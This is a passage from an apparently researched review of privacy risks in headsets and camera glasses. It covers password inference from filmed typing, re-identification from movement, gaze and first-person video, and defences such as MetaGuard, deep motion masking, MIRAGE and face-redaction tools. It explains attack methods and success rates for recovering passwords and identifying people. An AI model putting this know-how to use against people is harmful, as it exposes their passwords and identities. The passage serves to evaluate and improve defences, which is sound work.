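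| Medium | 64% | 40.28% |
| High | 136% | 3.08% |
| High, nearby keys only | 53% | 3.62% |

Restricting ghost characters to nearby keys cut the extra movement by more than half with almost no loss of protection.

Fifteen people then tried the keyboard, typing two passwords without ghost characters and eight with them. Tracking software detected an average of 10.5 key presses per password without ghost characters and 16.2 with them. Most participants averaged 40 to 60 seconds per password. Ghost characters increased typing time by a statistically significant amount, mostly because people paused when they first saw them. However, the two ordinary passwords came first, so practice may have hidden part of the slowdown. Participants rated the system's usability at 58.6 out of 100 on average, with scores from 25 to 90. The team had to discard three recordings in which ghost characters were mistaken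 for a bug.

### When the wearer is the observer

All the typing attacks above harm the person wearing the headset, who can at least install an update or stop sharing an avatar. Camera glasses can instead expose the password of someone the wearer records, who may not own a wearable device at all.

In *Watch and Crack*, Orenbach and Wool (2026) used Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to film 16 people typing passwords on a phone. Each participant typed 18 test passwords of 8 to 16 characters, half chosen by people and half randomly generated. The researcher wearing the glasses sat 0.8 to 1 metre away and left the recording light uncovered. The software tracked the typist's fingers without needing to read the screen, so a privacy filter over the display would not have stopped it.

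The software recovered the complete sequence of key presses for 77.8% of the passwords. The rate was 100% for three participants but only 27.8% and 33.3% for the two fastest typists, whose fingers barely moved between keys. The success rate also fell with length, from 93.8% of participants for the eight-character password chosen by a person to 50% for the 16-character random one.

The software can't determine exactly where each finger landed, so even a complete sequence gives it only a ranked list of candidate passwords. Orenbach and Wool estimated how long a computer would take to reach the right one, assuming that the attacker also had a leaked file of hashes, the scrambled form in which services store passwords, and could test ten billion guesses per second.

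Under those conditions, passwords chosen by people took hours to days to guess, even at 16 characters. Random passwords of up to 13 characters took less than an hour, while longer ones took centuries. For the passwords chosen by people, the team combined the video with statistics from 2.19 billion leaked passwords, which cut the number of guesses about a millionfold compared with either source alone.

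These times apply only when the software has recovered every key press, and they depend heavily on how the service stores its passwords. If a slower hash cut the guessing rate a thousandfold, one hour would become about six weeks. An attacker without the leaked file would have to guess through the login page, which usually allows only a few attempts.

The filming conditions were also favourable. The participants sat still, kept their screens and fingers in view, and practised each password beforehand. In further tests with two of the participants, the attack worked at up to 1.8 metres and was less reliable from the side than from the front. The team didn't test it in crowds or poor light.

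People can protect themselves by tilting the phone towards their body, which hides their fingers. Logging in with a fingerprint, a face scan or a password manager's autofill leaves no typing to film. Two-factor authentication protects the account even if someone recovers the password, but not other accounts that use the same password without a second check. In 2026, Meta introduced a feature that disables the camera if someone covers the recording light, but the light helps only if the person typing notices it.

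## How movement and gaze data are anonymised

Headset apps need movement data, so a defence usually has to change the data rather than withhold it. Other people should still see an avatar reach for the right object without being able to tell who is reaching. Simple changes, such as adding noise or sending only rotations, offer little protection against an attacker with enough training data. The best result so far comes from a neural network that gives the wearer a false movement style in each session. It cut the identification rate among 1,000 players from over 90% to under 4%, but its developers tested it in only one game and against a limited set of attackers.

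### Where a defence can act

Ibragimov and colleagues sort the 50 defence papers in their review by the point at which each method changes the data.

| Point of action | Examples | Who can still get the original data | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sensing | Different footwear, a cover over the eye tracker, deliberately altered behaviour | Nobody | 3 |
| Live stream | Noise or another change, added before apps and other users receive the data | Device maker | 27 |
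| Stored data | Changes to a recording before its release | Device maker and anyone with live access | 20 |

Defences that act before sensing are the only ones that work against the device maker, but researchers have studied them least. One reason may be that the wearer has to accept discomfort, extra effort or poorer tracking. For example, having everyone sit reduces the differences in their heights, which makes them harder to identify. But Aziz and Komogortsev (2024) point out in *Exploiting the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data* that sitting also limits what people can do with the headset.

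A defence on the live stream has to work almost instantly, because even a slight delay can make the wearer feel sick. It also can't use future movement to decide how to change the present frame. An attacker, by contrast, can spend days analysing a complete session. Software that protects stored recordings can also run slowly, but it can't protect copies made earlier.

How well any of these methods works depends on what the adversary knows. An oblivious adversary doesn't know that the data was protected, and typically uses a model trained on ordinary recordings. An adaptive adversary knows the method and trains a model to counter it, for instance by applying the same protection to recordings of known people and training on the results.

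### Sending fewer or different readings

The simplest defence is to withhold a type of data entirely, as Apple does when it keeps eye-tracking data from apps. Few apps could do without head and hand movement, so researchers have tried to reduce that data while keeping it useful. In 2020, Miller and colleagues suggested sending only the rotations of the joints, which removes direct evidence of height and reach. According to Nair and colleagues, this made people 75% less identifiable. But the same team later identified players from the rotation of the left hand alone, so the defence fails if an attacker already has a long record of someone's movement.

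Studies differ on whether sending velocities instead of positions makes people harder to identify. Moore and colleagues found in 2021 that it reduced identification accuracy by 57% in a training app with 60 users. In 2023, Rack and colleagues studied 63 people playing a shooting game and found that velocity and acceleration, measured relative to the body, increased identification accuracy, so they recommended using them to identify people.

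Both results could be correct. Velocities leave out height, which makes a classifier that relies on body size less accurate. They also leave out details that change between sessions, such as where the person stood, and this can make habits of movement easier for a classifier to detect. Moore's team used decision trees, while Rack's used a neural network, which may be better at finding such habits.

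Velocities conceal only the starting point of a movement, because adding them up over time recovers the rest of its path. Nair and colleagues note that an attacker could use this to work out how far a hand has rotated, which is enough to identify some players.

### Adding noise or reducing precision

Another approach keeps every channel but makes the readings less precise. Adding random noise makes the movement jitter. Smoothing replaces each position with the average of the last few, which softens sudden movements and adds a lag. Temporal downsampling holds each position for several frames, so the movement freezes and then jumps.

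Nair, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of degradation in *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification* and called their finding a "negative result". They concluded that it gives some justification for defences based on neural networks, despite the large amounts of data and computing power these need.

Jitter protects people poorly, partly because an attacker can remove most of it by averaging. Thirty seconds of movement at 30 frames per second contains 900 frames. If software adds independent noise of about 5 centimetres to every frame, the error in the wearer's average head height is only about 5 divided by the square root of 900, or 0.17 centimetres. The attacker can therefore still learn how tall the wearer is, even though the avatar shakes visibly.

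### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result. A random procedure *M* meets the definition if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one entry, and for any set *S* of possible outputs:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. Suppose an observer considers two heights equally likely before seeing the output. With an ε of 1, the output can make one height at most about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With an ε of 5, it can make one up to about 148 times as likely, which is a weak guarantee. Further calculation on the output can't weaken this limit.

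A company can add the noise centrally when it publishes statistics or trains a model, but then it has to hold the original data. With local differential privacy, software adds the noise before the data leaves the wearer's device, so the wearer doesn't have to trust the company's server.

### MetaGuard's noise for height

Nair, Munilla-Garrido and Song (2022), in *Going Incognito in the Metaverse*, applied the local version to headsets. Their program, MetaGuard, plugs into virtual reality apps and disguises particular measurements, including height, arm span, the distance between the eyes and the size of the room. The wearer can switch each defence on or off and choose low, medium or high privacy.

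For height, MetaGuard draws random noise from a Laplace distribution, in which small errors are more likely than large ones. The scale of the noise, which is also its average size, equals the range of possible heights divided by ε. For an assumed height range of 0.6 metres, the scale is 60 centimetres at an ε of 1, 20 centimetres at 3, and 12 centimetres at 5.

Noise this large would sometimes produce impossible heights, so MetaGuard uses a bounded version that redraws the noise until the result falls within set limits. Its actual limits are 1.496 and 1.826 metres, a range of 0.33 metres. By the same formula, the noise scale is 33 centimetres at the high privacy level (ε = 1), 11 at the medium level (ε = 3) and 6.6 at the low level (ε = 5).

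The software randomly picks a false height once, at the start of a session, and rescales the movement to match. If someone is 1.70 metres tall and the software picks 1.80, it multiplies the height of the headset by 1.80/1.70 in every frame. Adding 10 centimetres instead would be riskier, because a wearer lying on the floor would appear to float 10 centimetres above it, which would reveal the offset. To disguise arm span, the software scales the distance between the hands, so hands that touch in reality also touch in the app.

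The team replayed recordings from earlier studies through MetaGuard and repeated the original attacks:

| Privacy level | Correct among 511 video watchers | Correct among 55,541 Beat Saber players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 94.33% |
| Low | 81.10% | 15.59% |
| Medium | 45.29% | 6.10% |
| High | 26.51% | 2.19% |

Even at the high level, an attacker could identify about a quarter of the video watchers, compared with 0.2% by guessing. The team chose the ε values partly by trying the apps themselves, with one novice and one expert, and didn't run a user study. They also assumed that people would move the same way with MetaGuard switched on, but someone who notices that their virtual arms are too long might adjust their movements.

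### What repeated sessions give away

An attacker who can link many sessions to one wearer can reduce the noise by averaging across them. If the noise in each session is independent, the error in the average falls with the square root of the number of sessions. The table shows the typical error (the standard deviation) for the assumed 0.6-metre range, using an unbounded Laplace distribution.

| ε per session | One session | 25 sessions | 100 sessions | Total ε after 100 sessions |
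|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 cm | 17 cm | 8.5 cm | 100 |
| 3 | 28 cm | 5.7 cm | 2.8 cm | 300 |
| 5 | 17 cm | 3.4 cm | 1.7 cm | 500 |

MetaGuard's limits bias the average towards the middle of the range, but an attacker who knows the limits can correct for this.

The last column follows from a rule called sequential composition. When a procedure releases information about the same person several times, the total privacy loss is at most the sum of the separate ε values. After five sessions at an ε of 1, the guarantee is no better than for one session at an ε of 5. After 100 sessions, the output could make one height e^100 times as likely as another, so the guarantee sets no practical limit.

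The privacy loss also adds up across measurements. At the high privacy level, ε is only 1 for height but totals about 5 per session for all the measurements that MetaGuard disguises with noise.

Nair and colleagues therefore assume that nobody can link a wearer's sessions. That assumption fails if the wearer logs in to the same account each time. It can also fail without a login, because MetaGuard leaves hand rotations unchanged, and an attacker can use them to recognise the wearer. The wearer can prevent averaging by keeping the same false measurements permanently. The false height then links the wearer's sessions, but it doesn't reveal the true height.

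### The attack behind deep motion masking

The deep motion masking paper first showed that earlier defences were too weak. Its neural network, the one that recognised players from the rotation of one hand, learns how to summarise each second of movement instead of using fixed statistics. It could identify 500 Beat Saber players with more than 90% accuracy despite those defences.

That claim is based on the network correctly identifying 93.4% of recordings from the rotations of the two hands alone, which MetaGuard doesn't alter and a rotation-only defence still transmits. These players had unusually long records, but when the team later tested MetaGuard directly on more typical players, their best attack still succeeded 96.3% of the time.

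### How deep motion masking works

Deep motion masking tries to separate what people do from how they do it, then changes only the second. Nair and colleagues trained four neural networks in sequence:

1. The action model compares two recordings from different players and predicts whether they are playing the same level of the game. It was right for 99.4% of test pairs, so it had learned to recognise the action regardless of the player.
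2. The user model does the reverse. It compares recordings from different levels and predicts whether they come from the same player.
3. The anonymiser receives a recording and 32 random numbers, and produces an altered recording. During training, the action model penalises it for changing the action. The user model penalises it if one player looks like two people under the same random numbers, or like the same person under different ones.
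4. The normaliser removes jitter that the anonymiser introduces. It learns to predict the original recording from the altered one, but it never receives the random numbers, so it can only remove errors that are predictable across many recordings.

The software draws 32 random numbers at the start of each session and keeps them until the end. Other people therefore see a false movement style that stays the same within a session and changes in the next. The anonymiser uses only the last 30 frames, and the whole process takes less than a millisecond per frame, so it can run on a live stream.

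### Tests of unlinkability and appearance

The team measured unlinkability, meaning that an attacker who knows the players in one session can't recognise them in another. They chose 1,000 players with 30 to 100 recordings each, and used ten recordings per player for training and ten others for testing. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

| Attack model | Adversary | No protection | MetaGuard | Deep motion masking |
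|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (Miller) | Oblivious | 90.3% | 57.4% | 1.5% |
| Decision trees (Miller) | Adaptive | 90.3% | 79.5% | 1.2% |
| Decision trees (Nair) | Oblivious | 91.0% | 67.0% | 3.1% |
| Decision trees (Nair) | Adaptive | 91.0% | 84.3% | 3.5% |
| New neural network | Oblivious | 96.5% | 81.3% | 3.7% |
| New neural network | Adaptive | 96.5% | 96.3% | 0.1% |

Every attack succeeded at least 20 times as often against MetaGuard as against deep motion masking. MetaGuard also did much worse against adaptive adversaries, because they learned to ignore the disguised measurements and use the rest.

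The team thinks the 0.1% in the last row is so low because the anonymiser trained against a user model with the same design as this attacker, and so became especially good at misleading it. An attacker with a different design might do better, as the decision trees did.

The adaptive attackers also had limited training data, because they saw each player under one set of random numbers and never learned from several linked sessions. A stronger attacker could take a known person's original recordings, mask them hundreds of times with different random numbers, and train a model to find whatever stays the same. The team has published its code, so the attacker wouldn't need access to anyone's headset.

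To test whether masked movement looks natural, the researchers ran an online study with 182 participants, 149 of whom had played Beat Saber for at least 100 hours. Each participant watched 12 sets of four replays and tried to pick out the altered one, if any. They could slow the replays down, zoom in and change the viewpoint. The detection rate was 18% even for sets with no altered replay, because unsure participants tended to guess. The rate for deep motion masking was only slightly higher, and MetaGuard's was nearly three times that of deep motion masking.

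A computer can still tell masked and original movement apart with almost 100% accuracy. The method hides who is moving but not that their movement has been masked, which could make them stand out if few people used the method.

In simulated games, masking moved the players' cuts by an average of 6.5 centimetres relative to the centre of the block, though their scores changed by only 0.7%. The team considers masking unsuitable for remote medicine, competitive gaming or controlling equipment. They trained the system only on Beat Saber and don't claim it works elsewhere. Unlike MetaGuard, it offers no mathematical guarantee.

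### Attackers who train on masked movement

*MIRAGE* (Carr, Che and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, shows how much an adaptive attacker can recover from movement that a neural network has altered. It uses full-body recordings from a depth camera that tracks 25 joints. The network adds a correction to each frame, based on the frames so far. The researchers cite deep motion masking but leave a direct comparison with it to future work.

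The table compares MIRAGE with two earlier methods. One, by Moon and colleagues, corrects each frame separately. The other, DisentangledTMR, transfers the movement onto another person's skeleton and needs the complete recording. The results are for one type of classifier identifying a person from a group of 40, where guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. The last column shows how often a classifier retrained on the altered data recognised the action, such as drinking or waving.

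| Method | Identified by oblivious adversary | Identified by adaptive adversary | Action recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.4% | 75.4% | 89.1% |
| Moon and colleagues | 44.3% | 69.4% | 88.7% |
| DisentangledTMR | 22.1% | 12.2% | 55.4% |
| MIRAGE | 10.4% | 43.4% | 83.9% |

MIRAGE appears to be the best of the three methods against an attacker who doesn't adapt to the anonymisation. An adaptive attacker identifies people four times as often, and the strongest attacker that Carr and colleagues tried identified them 49.3% of the time. They conclude that MIRAGE "reduces identity leakage; it does not anonymize". Replacing the whole skeleton protects people better but makes their actions much harder to recognise.

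These figures don't apply directly to deep motion masking. MIRAGE always produces the same output from the same input, while deep motion masking draws new random numbers for each session. Full-body data also gives an attacker more information than three tracked points. Even so, the figure of 10% against oblivious attackers was a poor guide to how MIRAGE would perform against adaptive ones.

Average accuracy also hides differences between people. Under the oblivious attacks on MIRAGE, the most exposed person was 2.4 to 4.7 times as identifiable as the average, and one classifier recognised that person in 43.9% of recordings. The same two people were the most exposed for 7 of the 12 classifiers. A wearer with an unusual build or walk may therefore get much less protection than the average wearer.

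### Stored recordings

Public leaderboards are well suited to protecting movement data after it is stored. They need the original recording to check scores, and players who could alter their movements during play might cheat by extending their reach. After checking a score, the leaderboard could publish an altered recording and keep the original private.

Researchers usually judge methods for anonymising movement data by how far the altered movement departs from the original, assuming that people will accept smaller changes more readily. *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* (Ibragimov and Ragan, 2026) tested this assumption with 286 people. Each participant watched five Beat Saber replays altered by noise, smoothing or downsampling, with an average deviation of 1 to 11 centimetres. They rated how precise and well timed the movement looked,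 how much privacy risk remained, how much they trusted the protection, and how willing they would be to use it.

The distance in centimetres explained only 0.8% of the variation in each person's willingness to use the protection. Participants' other ratings explained 37.5%, and trust had the strongest association. Part of that difference may arise because people who like a replay rate it well on every question. The participants were also mostly young computer science students judging a stranger's movement on a web page. The study is still good evidence that distance alone is a poor measure of what people will accept.

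### Protecting gaze

The averaging problem is worse for gaze data because an eye tracker takes many nearly identical readings while the eye rests on one spot. At 90 readings per second, a pause of 0.3 seconds produces 27 readings. If software adds independent noise to each, averaging them reduces the error about fivefold. Standard differential privacy methods are therefore vulnerable to correlated data, a weakness that *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* mentions in its review of gaze protection. The same review reports that lowering the resolution and sampling rate of gaze data made people harder to identify, though without a formal guarantee.

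Other methods depend on what the app needs. Some researchers have applied differential privacy to heatmaps, which show where people looked overall, instead of releasing each eye movement. Others add "snow" pixels to the eye camera's picture to obscure the iris pattern while still letting the software measure gaze.

Wilson and colleagues proposed smoothing live gaze data. In the version that Aziz and Komogortsev tested, the software replaces each reading with a weighted average of the previous 108, which covers 1.2 seconds. This blurs the small, fast movements that help to identify people, but it also makes the reported gaze lag behind the eye. The lag matters little when gaze data animates an avatar's expression, but it is a serious problem when users select keys by looking at them. In Wilson and colleagues' study of 18 people, stronger noise harmed usability more than stronger smoothing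 did.

Protecting gaze data achieves little if the same headset sends unprotected head movement. Aziz and Komogortsev tested this with recordings of 38 people exploring virtual scenes in two sessions. They smoothed the gaze data and protected the head and hand data with the parts of MetaGuard that disguise height and arm span. They then trained a network to identify people from five-second windows of different combinations of protected and unprotected data.

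When only the gaze data or only the head and hand movement data was protected, the network could still identify people from the data left unprotected. An attacker doesn't need to know in advance which data that is, because trying each combination of eye, head and hand data will show which one works.

This is a small group, and the study used one dataset and one type of network. But the problem doesn't depend on those details, because each defence protects only the channels its designers considered. A new sensor, such as a face camera, can undo the protection on the existing ones.

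### How researchers test their defences

Most published defences have been tested only against weak attackers. Of the 50 defence papers in the review by Ibragimov and colleagues, 26 tested only oblivious adversaries (who don't know about the defence), 11 tested only adaptive ones (who do), and 5 tested both. The other eight are not in any of these groups, and the review lists several papers that tested no attack model.

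The 26 papers that tested only oblivious attackers may greatly overstate their protection, as the MIRAGE figures show. Testing only adaptive attackers is safer, but a careful evaluation needs both kinds of test. The review states that adaptive attackers consistently do better, yet in some cases in both DisentangledTMR and deep motion masking, the oblivious attacker identified more people.

The tests also vary in size, from 4 participants to 56,082, with a median of 61. A low identification rate among a few dozen people can't show how well a method would hide someone on a large platform. Most of the work is hard for outsiders to repeat, since only 18 of the 50 papers came with public code, data or other materials. Only 10 of the 30 defences that act before sensing or on the live stream were evaluated in a user study, even though the wearer would feel any loss of comfort or precision at those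 stages.

Most of the research also focuses on identity, with 42 papers on preventing recognition, six on demographic traits, six on health and one on mental states. Nair and colleagues argue that anonymising the wearer largely solves the other problems too, because nobody can then link an inferred trait to a particular person. That is reasonable for long-term profiles, but an app can also estimate a wearer's age from a few seconds of movement and immediately use it to choose an advertisement, without recognising the wearer from any earlier session.

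## First-person video and the redaction of faces and scenes

Camera glasses film outward, so the video almost never shows the wearer's face, but it does show their hands, home and daily routine. A trained model can often find other clips by the same person. The video also shows bystanders' faces. Software can blur most of them, but two detectors built for first-person footage missed 6% to 23% of faces in individual frames. Blurring a face also leaves clothing, voice and surroundings unchanged. Google has announced glasses that hide faces before its AI model receives a picture. They go on sale on 10 December 2026, so buyers can't yet check how well this works.

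### What video reveals about its wearer

In *EgoPrivacy*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can learn about camera wearers from their own footage. They used two existing video collections in which people wore a camera while other cameras filmed them from outside. The larger has 5,625 clips of 839 people in 131 places, and the smaller has 4,000 clips of 112 people in their homes. Paid annotators judged each wearer's gender, race and age group from the outside view, so these labels describe how the wearer looks to others.

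The team set seven tasks. Three ask for a trait, and the other four ask the model to find a matching clip. These are the best results on the larger collection, using only the first-person video as the starting point:

| Task | Random guess | Always the commonest answer | Off-the-shelf model | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (two groups) | 50% | 60.7% | 73.2% | 71.8% |
| Race (three groups) | 33.3% | 54.2% | 65.4% | 72.0% |
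| Age (three groups) | 33.3% | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| Another clip by the same wearer | 0.6% | – | 4.9% | 81.3% |
| An outside view of the same wearer | 0.6% | – | 7.3% | 50.3% |
| Another clip from the same place | – | – | 28.6% | 89.2% |
| The same moment filmed from outside | 0.09% | – | 2.0% | 15.4% |

The 80.7% accuracy for age means little, because a program that always guessed the wearers' most common age group would score 79.5%. The models did learn something about gender and race. The paper's abstract also reports 70–80% accuracy for identity and place with off-the-shelf models, but the results in the paper are far lower. An attacker needs labelled training footage to link a wearer's clips reliably.

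The 81.3% for linking clips is high, given that a random guess would succeed about once in 175 attempts. But the model may partly be recognising the place rather than the person, since recognising a kitchen is enough to find other clips by whoever cooks there. The trained model still linked 72.5% of clips in the smaller collection, which it had never seen, but those wearers were filming in their own homes. Whether the model recognises the person or the place wouldn't matter to someone building a profile from many clips, but it matters to a wearer who posts one video from home and another, anonymously, from somewhere else.

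The trait models transferred less well. One trained gender model's score fell from 68.9% to 54.7% on the home videos, while the best off-the-shelf model stayed above 70%.

An attacker who also has outside footage, such as surveillance video, can predict the wearer's traits more accurately. Li and colleagues had a model find the outside clips that best matched a first-person video, predict the wearer's traits from those, and combine the predictions. This raised the best result for gender to 79.5% and for race to 75.6%. The method can help even when the model finds the wrong person, because that person is usually of the same gender and race as the wearer.

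The team found that the wearer's hands stood out among the parts of the picture that influenced the predictions. However, a ready-made classifier given only the hands identified gender correctly 45.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so the models probably combined hands with other clues.

The wearer's walk also leaves a trace in the video, because a camera on the head moves with every step. Li and colleagues list earlier studies that identified wearers from this head motion, but the datasets in those studies had at most 32 people. *Ego-Surfing* (2016) describes a related method that uses the motion of a person's own camera to locate that person in videos other people have filmed. The method was meant to help people find and manage footage of themselves, but a stranger with the same two videos could also use it to find them.

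Some private information appears in recordings as readable text, so any model that can read text can collect it without inference. Ten people who reviewed their own recordings for *EgoVeil* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) pointed out home addresses on parcels, a Wi-Fi password on a router, names on identity badges and labels on pill bottles.

### Face recognition on glasses

Face detection locates a face in a picture. Face recognition identifies whose face it is by comparing it with pictures of known people.

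In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed how camera glasses could be used to identify strangers. Their project, I-XRAY, streamed video from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a computer, which searched the web for matching faces and then looked for the person's name and other details in public sources. The students didn't release the software. The glasses had no face recognition and only needed to supply a clear picture, so a manufacturer can't prevent this kind of identification just by leaving the feature out.

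Google has restricted face recognition on its glasses since 2013, when it announced that it would not approve face-recognition apps for its first model, Google Glass, until it had strong privacy protections in place, according to EPIC's *Google Glass and Privacy*. For the new glasses, Google Play bans apps that use the camera for real-time facial identification or social live-streaming, according to Pogorelec's *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (2026). The live-streaming ban matters because I-XRAY got its video from a live stream.

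KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem* reports that Shahram Izadi, who leads Google's XR work, said the company has no plans to add face recognition now or in the future. It also cites a February 2026 *New York Times* report that Meta was working on face recognition for its glasses. Google's rules cover apps in its store, but they can't stop a wearer from copying a saved photo to a computer and searching for the face there.

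### Redaction step by step

Redaction software starts with a detector, which draws a box around each possible face and gives it a confidence score. The operator sets a threshold, and the software ignores boxes that score below it. Raising the threshold leaves more faces unblurred but blurs fewer things that aren't faces. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026) reports that EgoBlur, Meta's open-source redaction software, "misses many objects" in road footage at its default threshold of 0.9, so the researchers also ran it at 0.5.

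Face size causes a similar problem. In the same study, removing the 8-pixel minimum face size caught a few more faces but produced about five times as many false detections. *InFlux++* (2026) handles faces of different sizes by running the detector on each picture at three resolutions, pooling the results and removing duplicates.

The software then links detections of the same face across frames. If it finds a face in frames 10 and 12, it can estimate where the face was in frame 11 and cover that area too. *RoboCap-10k* (2026), a collection of 10,000 hours of workplace video for training robots, does this forwards and backwards in time. It also enlarges each face's bounding box by 15% in case the box doesn't cover the whole face.

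Most systems then blur the area, though some replace the face with an artificial one, which looks more natural. Raina, Somasundaram and colleagues (2023), in *EgoBlur*, chose blurring because researchers hadn't tested replacement extensively on first-person video. The blur has to be strong because a weak one can leave sensitive details visible.

Finally, the software saves a new video and passes it on. The RoboCap team releases only videos encoded from the blurred frames, so recipients can't undo the blur by recovering the original. Anyone who receives the video before this point, which can include a company's human reviewers, sees it unredacted.

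### How many faces detectors find

Raina and colleagues tested EgoBlur on 18,508 frames from Meta's Aria research glasses, in which annotators had marked 23,242 faces. EgoBlur found 93.8% of them in colour and 89.9% in greyscale. On a separate set of videos of paid participants, it found 99.8% of faces, with almost no difference between skin tones, ages or genders.

The remaining errors depend heavily on where the face is in the picture. EgoBlur found 43.0% of truncated (only partly visible) faces in colour footage and 50.2% in greyscale. In dark scenes, it found 85.4% of faces in colour footage and 75.8% in greyscale.

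Meta has since released a second generation of *EgoBlur*, trained on another 250,000 images. Its page describes tests on an internal dataset but gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't compare it with the first version. According to the page, the face model takes about 21 milliseconds per two-megapixel picture on a graphics processor and 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. An hour of video at 30 frames per second would therefore take 38 minutes on the graphics processor and 45 hours on the ordinary one. A pair of glasses would need a much lighter model, or would have to send unredacted pictures to a faster machine.

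*RoboCap-10k* reports more recent figures, based on footage from employees who wore a hat with six cameras during their shifts. The team trained its own face detector on about 1,000 hours of this footage and tested it on 1,336 faces from other sessions. The table shows how many of these faces the detector found at two thresholds.

| Faces | At 0.2 false detections per frame | At 0.05 false detections per frame |
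|---|---|---|
| All | 87.7% | 77.3% |
| In the outer quarter of the picture | 85.1% | 71.2% |
| Smallest (24–32 pixels) | 69.8% | 51.1% |

The team released its data using the stricter setting, even though it misses nearly twice as many faces, because false detections often blur the hands or tools that a robot is supposed to learn from. Tracking then recovers some of the missed faces, but the published rates don't include that step.

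RetinaFace, a widely used open-source detector, found 90.5% of faces in the colour footage from Aria glasses but only 25.1% in the hat footage at the stricter setting. The hat's cameras have fisheye lenses and often capture faces from above, while most detectors are trained on photographs taken at eye level. A detection rate measured on one camera therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate on another.

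### How misses add up over an hour

At 30 frames per second, an hour of video has 108,000 frames. If a bystander's face is in view the whole time and the detector misses it in 1% of frames, the face is visible in 1,080 frames, or 36 seconds of video. The next table gives the same calculation for other miss rates, including the 6.2% from EgoBlur's colour test. Its last column covers a bystander who is in view for only 10 seconds, or 300 frames. If *m* is the miss rate and errors are independent, the chance that the face is visible in at least one of those frames is 1 − (1 − *m*)^300.

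| Missed per frame | Exposed frames in an hour | Chance of exposure in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2% | 6,696 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1,080 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 108 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 11 | 3% |

In practice, errors in neighbouring frames aren't independent, because the frames are almost identical. If the detector misses a face that is half outside the picture, it will probably miss it again a thirtieth of a second later. Suppose the same 1,080 misses come in 18 runs of two seconds each. The chance that a 10-second encounter overlaps one of these runs is about 6%, rather than 95%. Fewer bystanders are exposed, but each is visible for much longer.

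Clustering also makes tracking less useful. A simple tracker might cover a face whenever the detector found it in the frame just before or after. If errors were independent at 1%, the face would stay visible only when the detector missed it three times in a row, about once in nine hours of video. But if the detector missed the face for two seconds, the same tracker would cover only the first and last of the 60 frames. A tracker that uses more distant frames can fill longer gaps, but it has to estimate where the face moved.

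Missed faces do seem to cluster in real footage. *The Visual Experience Dataset* (2024), a collection of over 200 hours of first-person video, reports that the face detector RetinaFace found over 99% of faces in a sample of typical frames but just over 87% in an audit of the most challenging sessions. An average detection rate can therefore obscure a large difference between people. Someone sitting beside the wearer, at the edge of the picture, could be exposed for most of a conversation while the person opposite is hidden almost throughout.

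A face search can work from one clear frame. Many of the faces that detectors miss are small, dark or cut off, so they are also harder to recognise, and the number of exposed frames overstates how many people an attacker could identify. But a face that moves from the edge of the frame towards the centre may be clear for a moment before the detector finds it.

### What remains when faces are hidden

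Blurring faces does almost nothing to protect the wearer's privacy, because their face doesn't appear in first-person video, except perhaps in a mirror. All the clues about the wearer that *EgoPrivacy* describes, such as hands and rooms, remain visible.

Bystanders with blurred faces also remain recognisable to people who know them. A neighbour could easily name the blurred man in a red coat who sits in the wearer's kitchen every evening. The coat links one clip to another, the kitchen shows where he is, and the presence of the wearer and other guests narrows down who he might be. If the video has sound, his voice may identify him even to a stranger. One unblurred photo of him from the same evening would be enough to link his face to the blurred clips.

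*RoboCap-10k* removes faces, contains no audio, and does not identify the site, employer or participant in its metadata. However, it includes the path of the wearer's head and the position of 21 points on each hand, both of which can help to identify people. The video also shows real workplaces, which colleagues could recognise from the room alone.

### Redaction that depends on the wearer and the context

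A list of objects to hide can't capture everything people consider private. For *EgoVeil*, ten people wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses in daily life and recorded about six hours of video in total. They marked the areas they wanted hidden and explained why. Three wanted to hide the address labels on parcels, while two others were happy to share unopened parcels. Participants were willing to show a blank computer screen but not one that showed email. They often wanted to hide only part of an object, such as the label on a pill bottle. One wanted to hide their leg shaking because they considered it a bad habit.

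Wang and Zhang designed their system around these differences. It divides each frame into regions, and a model that interprets images describes what each one reveals, such as "recipient name, home address". This model has no access to the wearer's preferences. A language model then compares the description with up to three similar cases that the wearer has already decided, and scores two options, Keep and Mask. If the scores are close, the system chooses Ask, which leaves the decision to the wearer, and saves the answer for next time.

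Running all this on every frame would be slow, so the system tracks each region and reuses its decision for up to two seconds. If a phone switches from a map to a private message during that time, the message could stay visible until the next check.

The researchers tested the system by replaying each person's clips in order. They trained the language model on data from the other nine people and allowed it to use only decisions from earlier clips.

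| Method | Private regions it masked | Masked regions that were private |
|---|---|---|
| General image model | 7.9% | 43.0% |
| General image model with past decisions | 25.4% | 17.6% |
| EgoVeil without the wearer's past decisions | 61.6% | 16.0% |
| Full EgoVeil | 84.4% | 58.0% |

The full system left about one in six private regions visible, and about four in ten of the regions it masked were ones the wearer would have left visible. Wang and Zhang emphasise a balanced accuracy of 91.9%, which is the average of the success rates for private and non-private regions. That figure implies the system left about 99.4% of non-private regions visible. Non-private regions are so much more common that even this small error rate produced many unnecessary masks.

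The wearer's past decisions made the biggest difference. On the last fifth of each person's clips, the system masked 25.1% of private regions with no history and 92.2% with the full history. The higher figure assumes that the wearer has confirmed every earlier decision, which nobody would do in practice because the annotated frames contained roughly 900 regions per minute of video. When the system could ask about only 5% of decisions, 39.6% of its questions concerned a decision it would have got wrong, compared with 15.9% for questions chosen at random. But 5% could still mean dozens of questions per minute, though tracking would remove many repeats.

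The test was a simulation with ten people, and nobody used the system live. The system also learned only what the wearer considered private, and a bystander has no way to tell it that they want to be hidden.

### Google's safeguards for its new glasses

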